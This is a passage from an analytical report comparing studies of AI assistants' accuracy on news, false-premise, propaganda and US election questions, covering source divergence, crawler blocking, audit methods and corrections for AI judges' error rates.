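An error in a Hindi answer illustrates source divergence. On 9 February BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant mariners were Indian. Asked in Hindi for the percentage, GPT-5 answered 10% and cited sagarsandesh.in, an English-language shipping site. English-language maritime reports commonly give 10% to 12%, probably because they cover a different period or group of workers. GPT-5 found a page on the right subject with a different number and reported that number accurately, without mentioning that other figures existed.

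The researchers call such replies "smart wrong" answers because they are consistent with the page the assistant used. "Wrong" here means that the answer differed from one article. The question about mariners did not mention the BBC, and a shipping expert might well have answered 10%.

In some cases counted as errors, the article itself may have been the weaker source. The BBC reported that 125 million viewers had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, with the explanation that 125 million was the average audience for the game. Its answer also included an estimate of 128.2 million for the show, based on Nielsen ratings, but this figure was not among the options. The BBC gave the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek* as "about six million". Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose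 five million.

Accepting every source-divergence answer would raise average accuracy from 88% to 92%, but that would be too generous, because many of these answers would mislead readers. For example, the BBC's Arabic service reported that Morocco had evacuated around 180,000 residents of the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 gave the number as 50,000, from a Ukrainian news site, and then picked the option for 10,000. The site's figure may have been an early count, but a newspaper reader would expect the latest count, or at least a date beside the older one.

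Some errors came from the multiple-choice format. Asked which department housed India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 correctly wrote that it was the Cabinet Secretariat, but then selected the letter for the Ministry of External Affairs. A person reading the explanation would have learned the correct fact. Other errors would have misled any reader. The BBC reported that a town councillor in British Columbia, waiting for news of his wife during a school shooting, heard nothing until after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro did not find that detail. It took the start of the attack, added the "more than two hours" that pupils had spent in lockdown, and gave 15:30 as the time he learned she was safe. Errors like this, in which the model replaced evidence with its own reasoning, made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of any other assistant's.

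Misreading and dropped qualifiers, both forms of distortion, account for only about 5% of the errors. The multiple-choice format probably lowers that share, since an assistant picking one of five options has little chance to paraphrase badly or alter a quotation. The finding that assistants nearly always used a correct source correctly therefore applies to picking out single facts, and is much weaker evidence of how well they write several paragraphs.

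The categories are also approximate. Three AI judges sorted the errors, and all three agreed on just over half of them. In 141 cases each judge chose a different category, and a fixed order of priority decided the result. A retrieval failure can also come from the model rather than the search index, because the model usually writes the search terms and chooses among the results. The researchers still expect better searching to help more than better models, and several groups have tested ways to improve search.

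### With web search switched off

The researchers also tested the same assistants on the English questions without web search. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4 lost the most, going from an average of 0.8 errors on each day's 25 questions to 12.2, and GPT-5 lost the least. In Hindi, search added only about 15 points to GPT-5's score, which is consistent with it often failing to find the right Hindi page.

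A score above 50% without access to the day's news is well above the 20% expected from random guessing. Many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories, so an assistant could rule out options that did not fit what it had learned in training. This is another reason to treat the multiple-choice scores as upper limits.

Open questions show more clearly what assistants do when they have not found the news. Bridgman and Owen asked about Canadian stories with search off, including events after each model's training cutoff. GPT-5 mini gave a substantive account of 72% of these later events, and 69% of those accounts were inaccurate. It said the Bank of Canada had held interest rates in June 2024, but the bank had cut them. Asked about that month's water crisis in Calgary, which followed a burst main, it described flash floods and overwhelmed storm drains. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a substantive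 answer for only 7% of later events and declined the rest. The larger OpenAI model in the study gave substantive answers for 24%.

### Citations and accuracy

The assistants that cited sources most often were not reliably the most accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. Across the six assistants, the rank correlation between citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is not statistically significant. Citation frequency is therefore a poor guide for choosing between assistants, but it may still be related to accuracy, because with only six data points even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance.

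It also doesn't show whether a given assistant's answers are more reliable with a citation than without one, which a reader looking at a single answer would want to know. The researchers told every assistant to cite its sources, so the rates in everyday use could be lower.

### How blocking and licensing affect which outlets appear

The share of answers citing the BBC, in the table's last column, varies far more than accuracy does. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, although the BBC had published the article behind every question. The BBC uses its robots.txt file to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and it has threatened legal action against Perplexity for using its content. A company that respects the file will rarely cite the BBC, however good its search is. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's high rate reflects looser compliance.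 They point to a report by DataDome, which detects automated web traffic. It found that one request to Grok to fetch a page produced 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of them identifying itself as Grok.

The other assistants answered most questions despite the block. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% without citing the BBC once, so the facts must usually have been available elsewhere. Accuracy would probably be lower for a small regional paper, because the BBC is prominent in search indexes and other outlets widely repeat its stories. But some assistants could not open the original articles at all, which would pull their scores down. The study cannot separate these opposing effects.

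News sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than most sites do. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that more than 14% of news and politics sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's main crawler, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Fewer sites blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search. Across all kinds of site, 6% blocked Perplexity's crawler and 6.5% blocked the one ChatGPT uses when a user asks a question. Some news outlets blocked every popular AI crawler except the one from a company they had a licensing agreement with.

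Blocking crawlers did not reliably keep articles out of answers in the Tow Center test. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten from National Geographic, which blocks its crawler and puts the articles behind a paywall. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the text quoted or copied on other sites. Paywalls also made little difference in Bridgman and Owen's study, where four models covered an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of answers about paywalled stories and 70% of answers about free ones. In most cases another outlet had published the same news for free.

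Blocking affects which outlets AI tools cite. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools with personalisation off and analysed more than 2,500 links. In IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the BBC did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini, but it was used in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News not to allow use of their content (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Perplexity used the BBC despite a block on its crawlers, according to Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026).

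The contrast between Google's two products probably comes from how publishers can block them. A setting called Google-Extended lets publishers bar Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search. AI Overviews are part of Search, so opting out of them is a much harder choice. Microsoft's Copilot raises a similar problem because it shares a crawler with Bing, and none of the Tow Center's 20 publishers blocked that crawler.

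Licensing deals had less predictable effects. In the Tow Center test, Time, which had agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. But ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, had an agreement with OpenAI, and it gave no link for that one. These results show that a contract does not guarantee correct citation, but ten excerpts per outlet are too few to show much more.

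A licensing deal may matter more for how often an outlet appears. The Guardian licenses its journalism to OpenAI, and IPPR found it in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 4% for the Telegraph and none for the Daily Mail. But the Guardian was also Gemini's most frequent source, at 53%, so the OpenAI deal cannot fully explain how often it appears.

The tools' citations were concentrated on a few outlets. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's links to journalism went to a single brand. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, applied a standard index of market concentration to IPPR's data and found AI tools much more concentrated than other routes to news. The sample of 100 queries is small, but *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that every model in a larger public dataset of AI search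 answers also gave a few outlets a disproportionate share of its news citations.

*When Search Eats the Web* (2026), which models the effect of AI answers on publishers, cites research showing that large publishers lose traffic when they block AI crawlers. It also cites work finding that blocking does little damage to a system's general knowledge but harms its answers in specialised fields when the major publishers in those fields opt out. For news, answers about investigations and local reporting would be most at risk, because other outlets are less likely to have the same facts.

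These patterns may not last. IPPR warns that an AI tool's choice of sources can change overnight. In May and June 2025, while the EBU's participants had lifted their blocks, ChatGPT cited BBC articles in its answers to BBC staff. In IPPR's test, published in January 2026, it cited none.

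## Tests with false premises and circulating false claims

In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine for the damage. Someone who had seen those posts might ask an AI assistant, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" The question contains a false premise, which a good answer corrects first. All six chatbots asked this question in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did so. Assistants do worse when the falsehood is subtler or when few reliable pages contradict it.

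A neutral question can also lead to a false answer. If someone asks whether Ukraine bombed the monastery and the search returns mostly Kremlin-aligned sites, an assistant that relays them faithfully will repeat a false claim. These tests measure whether an assistant can recognise a mistaken question or an unreliable source. The tests built from BBC articles barely measured that ability because their premises were true.

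### One altered fact

Suzgun and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside their test on same-day BBC news. They had Gemini 3 Flash change one fact in English questions from four days of that test, which gave 100 questions for each assistant. They excluded Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the questions, and GPT-4o mini because its scores were already low.

One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., who had supposedly just died at 84, but it was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. Another asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, but the matching option, six friends and three mountain guides, described the nine people who died. A careful reader could have spotted that error just by adding up the people in the option.

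Each question had a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer", and an assistant scored a point by choosing it. The four assistants' scores fell from between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions to between 19% and 70% on the questions with false premises.

| Assistant | Flagged the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
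| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would have scored about 17%. It answered the Jackson question with "The birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. is Jesse Louis Jackson Jr." This is true, but it doesn't correct the false report of a death.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude flagged the most false premises, yet Grok 4 chose the correct option most often. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's searches often turned up the true facts even when it didn't notice the false premise. If none of the first five options matched those facts, Grok could choose the sixth without pointing out that the question was wrong, and it must have done so at least 11 times.

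Claude, by contrast, flagged 78 false premises but chose the correct option only 46 times, so in at least 32 cases it recognised the error and still picked a wrong answer. Some wrong picks in a test like this could still help a reader. One option in the Jackson question was Jesse Louis Burns, the father's real birth name. An assistant that explained the mix-up and chose that option would have given a useful reply but been marked wrong.

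In everyday use, flagging a false premise probably matters at least as much as choosing the right option, because it warns the reader that something is wrong. GPT-5 also did worst on this measure, accepting 64% of the falsehoods.

With 100 questions each, chance could explain a gap of up to about 14 points between two assistants, so it is uncertain whether Claude is less accurate than Gemini, but GPT-5's last place is not in doubt. Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive and do not present them as a measure of routine behaviour. The questions were in English only, and a program altered the facts in ways that would be hard to catch, whereas people who misremember a story may make more obvious mistakes.

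### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, runs a recurring audit of chatbots using false claims already spreading online. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses ten claims from the company's own catalogue, and staff write three prompts for each, making 30 per chatbot. The neutral prompt asks about the claim without taking a side, and the leading prompt assumes that it is true. The malicious prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards.

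NewsGuard's analysts then classify each answer as a "debunk" if it refutes the claim or a "non-response" if it gives no judgment on it. Any answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even with a caveat.

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes these changes to chatbots that began searching the web, stopped declining questions about the news, and started treating unreliable sites as credible.

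The company also published results for two of the months in between, June (NewsGuard, 2025) and July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025).

| Month | Repeated the claim | Declined | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots repeated more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier, but they also refuted more (65%, up from 51%). Excluding refusals, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the headline figures. Which comparison matters more depends on how refusals affect readers, since someone who gets no answer may be more likely to look elsewhere than someone who gets a false one.

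The monthly figures also make the trend doubtful. The rate jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. Chatbots were already answering nearly every question in July, so the end of refusals cannot explain that. The jump probably came from the choice of claims. NewsGuard picks ten new ones each time, and a single claim that every chatbot repeated on every prompt would add ten points.

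Scores for individual chatbots rest on even less data. NewsGuard first named the chatbots in September 2025, when it published the August results. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported rates of 10% for Claude, about 17% for Gemini and nearly half for Perplexity. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% is three answers. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is too large to be due to chance, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers, which could be chance.

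The 2026 results fall within the same range. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found a rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2. NewsGuard tested the same 11 in May but did not put the rate on its public page. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a separate NewsGuard audit of ten pro-China claims, which chatbots given typical user prompts repeated in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the news sources available in each language.

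### Are propagandists targeting the chatbots?

NewsGuard argues that some governments flood the web with articles partly so that chatbots will pick them up. Its main example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that LLM grooming, or seeding the web with propaganda for chatbots to repeat, works. From Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite such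 sites when there is little credible material on a subject, known as a data void. Thirteen prompts are too few to rule out a larger effect on other claims. But the explanation fits the evidence on fact-checks, and it suggests that reliable reporting on obscure claims would help more than blocking particular sites.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

These rates don't show whether people would do better without a chatbot. NPR and NewsGuard tested that in mid-July 2026, and NPR published the results at the end of August. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had appeared since December 2025. For each one, they wrote a neutral question and a leading one, but no malicious prompts. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

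The chatbots fully corrected the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*, reports that the narrative went entirely unchallenged in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and on 18 of 120 search results pages (15%).

NPR's rule for search engines was lenient. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good article among several bad ones passed. A hurried reader might well click on a bad one, which makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. But 15 narratives are a small sample, and if Yandex produced many of the 18 failures, the chatbots' advantage over Google alone would be smaller.

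NPR collected 62 AI summaries that appeared above the search results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most corrected the falsehood, but they failed to challenge it at a higher rate than the ordinary links below them. Google's AI Overviews appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half, and most of those did not correct the claim. The advantage of chatbots over search therefore doesn't extend to the many people who see AI-written answers only at the top of a search page.

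NPR rated nearly a fifth of the chatbots' answers as muddled, meaning they fell between a full correction and an outright failure. One question was about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could not find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted they help much after several paragraphs of disinformation.

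These muddled answers largely explain why NPR was pleasantly surprised while NewsGuard was raising the alarm. NewsGuard's monitor counts a claim repeated with a caveat as misinformation. By that standard, up to a quarter of the chatbot answers in the NPR test failed, close to the 24% that Lin and Blachez found in English the same month. The 7% figure covers only answers that were entirely wrong.

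Google objected that many of the "failed" responses had given useful context and links, and that the questions were too rare to represent normal use. It also told NPR that it had updated some of the responses. Microsoft's summaries no longer appear for the failed questions NPR shared with the company. Repeating the test with the same questions may therefore give better results even if the products have not improved in general.

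### Before and after a fact-check

Some narratives in the NPR test were months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. A claim is harder to judge on the day it appears. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) began testing how assistants handle such new claims. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

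Many of the errors involved pictures. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and Grok said footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Full Fact does not say how many questions were asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the 39 errors.

OpenAI replied that the reporters had used the developer interface and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The second point is serious, because an assistant that cannot open a post has only the wording of the question to go on. A real user might also paste in a link, but would more likely upload the picture. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims when Google retested them on its own website. By then Full Fact had published its articles, so Gemini could find the answers online.

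Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, and the results show that an article can correct some errors but not all. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now answered correctly. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as genuine. Grok dropped an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

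A larger study by Wack and colleagues, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, points the same way. They collected 2,268 responses from four models to 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses, repeated it in 3% and gave no clear answer in 16%. When at least one certified fact-checker had debunked a fabrication, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Fact-checkers tend to pick prominent claims, which other outlets are also more likely to have covered, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

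### Why these are not everyday error rates

The rates of 25% and 35% in these tests apply to questions about claims that the organisers chose because they were false and spreading. Most questions about the news involve no such claim, so the rates do not mean that a quarter or a third of news answers are false. If two in every 100 news questions touched on such a claim, and an assistant repeated it a quarter of the time, one answer in 200 would be affected. Nobody has published the true share of such questions, and it is probably higher among people who spend a lot of time on sites that carry propaganda. The tests also miss ordinary mistakes. NPR checked only the gist of each answer, so a wrong date or casualty figure could pass.

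NewsGuard's malicious prompts make its figure even less representative of ordinary use. The company justifies them by pointing out that some people use chatbots to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test for it, but a propagandist who gets a false article from a chatbot has not been misinformed. The headline rate combines these prompts with the neutral and leading ones, although only the neutral and leading prompts resemble questions from a reader trying to find something out.

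NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells source ratings and data on false claims, and NewsGuard (2025) lists fine-tuning and safeguards for AI models among their uses, so a high failure rate helps advertise its products. The NPR test was only partly independent of the company, because NewsGuard supplied the false narratives and the fact-checks NPR used to score the answers. The study by Wack and colleagues is a better check. It found that 19% of answers repeated a fabrication or left it unresolved, a rate somewhat lower than NewsGuard's recent figures but comparable to them.

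## Audits of political and election answers, and why audits disagree

Between September 2025 and October 2026, before the US midterm elections of 3 November, at least seven groups tested AI assistants on political questions. Most of the questions were ones a voter might ask and contained no falsehood. The headline failure rates ranged from 0% to 90%, and the largest audit ranked the assistants in nearly the reverse order of the Stanford test on same-day BBC news.

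### NewsBench

That largest audit, NewsBench, came out in May 2026. Its publisher, Forum AI, is a start-up co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the company gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts on subjects from foreign affairs to consumer advice, and graded 12,542 answers using AI judges (language models that grade another model's answers). Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other specialists from both parties first defined what makes a good answer, and Forum AI then adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

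About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. A long answer with one wrong date counts the same in these rates as an answer that is wrong throughout.

Some of the errors were large. Gemini's answer put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums for 2026 at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude credited two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Answers about finance contained many smaller errors, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a year-to-date return presented as a 12-month return.

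Forum AI led its announcement with the finding that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* explains that an answer failed if it fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Just under 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Another 54% failed only because of their slant or sources.

That still leaves part of the 90% unexplained. Across all topics, almost a quarter of answers failed the neutrality check and 15% cited a state-controlled foreign outlet. Even if no answer failed in more than one way, these failures and the factual errors would total only about 75%. Either the election answers did much worse than average on neutrality and sources, or Forum AI also marked answers down for citing other sources, such as the retailers, banks and consultancies cited in more than 45% of all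 answers.

Neutrality is also harder to grade than the accuracy of a date. Forum AI gave the assistants two opposite statements, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT endorsed whichever one it was given, and Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini engaged with each without taking sides. Most readers would accept those verdicts, but many of the other 3,134 prompts must have produced answers that were harder to judge. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. The other three companies did not comment.

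### How an AI judge's mistakes change the rate

Agreement of 86% with the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every answer would agree with them 70% of the time if 30% of the answers contained an error.

Correcting a rate for a judge's mistakes takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of error-free answers that it passes. The rate a judge reports is a mixture of errors it caught and false alarms:

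observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists apply to imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Forum AI's report gives only the judge's overall agreement, not its sensitivity or specificity. If both are 0.86, the observed 30% becomes 0.16 / 0.72, or 22%. Gemini's rate falls from 25% to 15%, Claude's from 41% to 38% and Grok's from 43% to 40%. ChatGPT's 9% becomes minus 7%, which is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.86 would wrongly flag 14% of a set of perfect answers, so it could never report a rate as low as 9%. The judge's specificity on ChatGPT's answers must therefore have been at least 0.91.

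The equal values are an assumption, and the impossible result for ChatGPT is a reason to doubt it. A judge that raises fewer false alarms must miss more real errors to reach the same 86% agreement. With a specificity of 0.95, the true error rate across all four assistants would be about 38%, higher than the rate Forum AI reported. The true rate would be 16% if every disagreement was a false alarm and 44% if every disagreement was a missed error. Even this range assumes that the 86% holds for the accuracy grades alone and for the mix of answers in the audit.

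If the judge is equally strict with every assistant, though, errors of this kind pull the reported rates closer together but leave them in the same order. The ranking could change only if the judge treated some assistants differently, for instance by finding more fault with a particular style of writing.

### Questions about how to vote

State law sets registration deadlines and identification rules, so graders can check answers about them more firmly than answers about the economy. In an early test in January 2024, a bipartisan group of election officials and AI experts questioned popular chatbots, and the Associated Press (2024) reported that the false and misleading answers threatened to disenfranchise voters.

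The most detailed of the later audits is by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, asked in English and Spanish. Researchers first used official sources to write a full answer to every question. A language model then flagged possible problems in the assistants' replies, and seven analysts graded them by hand.

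In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% left out something a voter might need, 6% were out of date and 6% were plainly wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question only once, and each model's English score is based on 150 answers, so gaps of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

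Many of the errors came from rules that had changed. In Arizona, a voter whose signature on a mail ballot does not match the one on file has five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the previous deadline of five business days. A voter who relied on that answer could have been two days late. For Pennsylvania, every model answered in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not.

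The models did better when asked directly about a rule. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. The models mentioned the signature in 10 of 12 answers to direct questions about the number, but in only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail in Utah.

Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, and omissions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap with English. The models usually had the main fact right but left out an exception or a deadline. Answers without citations were much worse in both languages, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

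ISD chose states with recent changes in election law and other complications, so its rates probably overstate the problem nationwide. It also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack election safeguards that the companies build into their apps.

In *AI and Elections* (2026), States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, found far fewer errors with simpler questions. In September and October 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search summaries and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a verifiable error. In January and February 2026, none did. The second round covered three states instead of six and asked more kinds of questions, so the two rounds are not directly comparable.

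A finding of zero errors in this study is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. During the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links, which cannot contain a false statement. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. Even if the other 323 had all been written answers, finding no errors in them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

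States United also did not count omissions as errors. When researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers. ISD would presumably have failed many of those answers. The two studies agree fairly well on outright mistakes alone, since ISD's 12% rate of wrong or outdated answers came from harder questions and included weaker models.

Later tests by other groups found more mistakes. Innovating for the Public Good, another nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions from voters. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, gives the results for October 2026. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were faulty, compared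 with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county, which requires identifying each address's congressional district. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found that 48% of more than 3,000 guides gave no district, and that 22% of the rest gave the wrong one. So about 41% of all the guides named the right district and about 11% named a wrong one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they rarely named a district.

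If a ranking counts only errors, an assistant can therefore rank higher by leaving a question unanswered. Whether it deserves the higher rank depends on what it offers instead. A link to the state's official lookup tool serves a voter better than a guess. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned the state election site in 88% of its answers about polling places but in only 34% of its answers to other questions.

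### Conspiracy theories about elections

The assistants were much better at rejecting election myths than at explaining election rules. ISD also asked five leading questions per state, about subjects such as rigged voting machines and voting by noncitizens. The models refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%, respectively. They did worse on vaguer claims. Five of the six models failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's completed ballots) in North Carolina. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked only about 30 of them (5%). The grader's estimated accuracy was 92% to 100%, so its errors could be more common than the endorsements it found.

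Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, questioned chatbots repeatedly while posing as believers in conspiracy theories. Every chatbot disputed every theory, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. But one answer in three contained a factual error, and one in three had a broken link or misleading citation. Half had at least one of these faults, so about one in six must have had both.

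Assistants can thus reject a false story while getting details of the rebuttal wrong. Norden worries that such errors will give people who believe the story a reason to dismiss the rest of the answer. Many of the broken links led to pages from the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency that, according to Norden, the Trump administration had taken down, so not all of them were the chatbots' fault.

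### Partisan and state-controlled sources

ISD found no tendency among the six models to cite partisan sources. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations in answers to ISD's ordinary questions. Three months later, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had cited partisan sites in nearly half of their answers about the campaign.

NewsGuard's analysts studied "pink slime" sites, which publish partisan material disguised as local news. They picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote prompts about candidates and issues that those sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from the analysts' article in Politico magazine. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers, and 48.2% cited at least one of the sites. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Only one answer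 mentioned that a site was partisan.

The two findings are compatible because the questions differed. States publish their own pages on registration and voter ID, so an assistant has good sources to choose from. Fewer outlets write about a House candidate's views on prices, and NewsGuard deliberately chose subjects that partisan sites covered. Its 48.2% applies only to those subjects, not to election questions in general. The choice of sites also affects the result. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, which the analysts thought might reflect left-leaning sites publishing more often. NewsGuard also has an especially direct commercial interest here. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard's $4.95-a-month browser extension displays source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

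An NPR investigation, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), supports the finding without relying on NewsGuard. Huo asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive race, and nobody could establish who ran them. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that a company can screen out at least some of them.

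Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that campaigns are thinking about how to format their material so that AI models will use it (*AI is getting better at election facts*). Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at the video platform Rumble, used AI tools to build a voter guide called the Ballot Brief. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which Copilot cited the guide in 75% of its election answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Ezrick told the Post that accuracy is very important to him and that the site draws on official sources. These citations give one little-known site a great deal of influence, though they are not errors in themselves.

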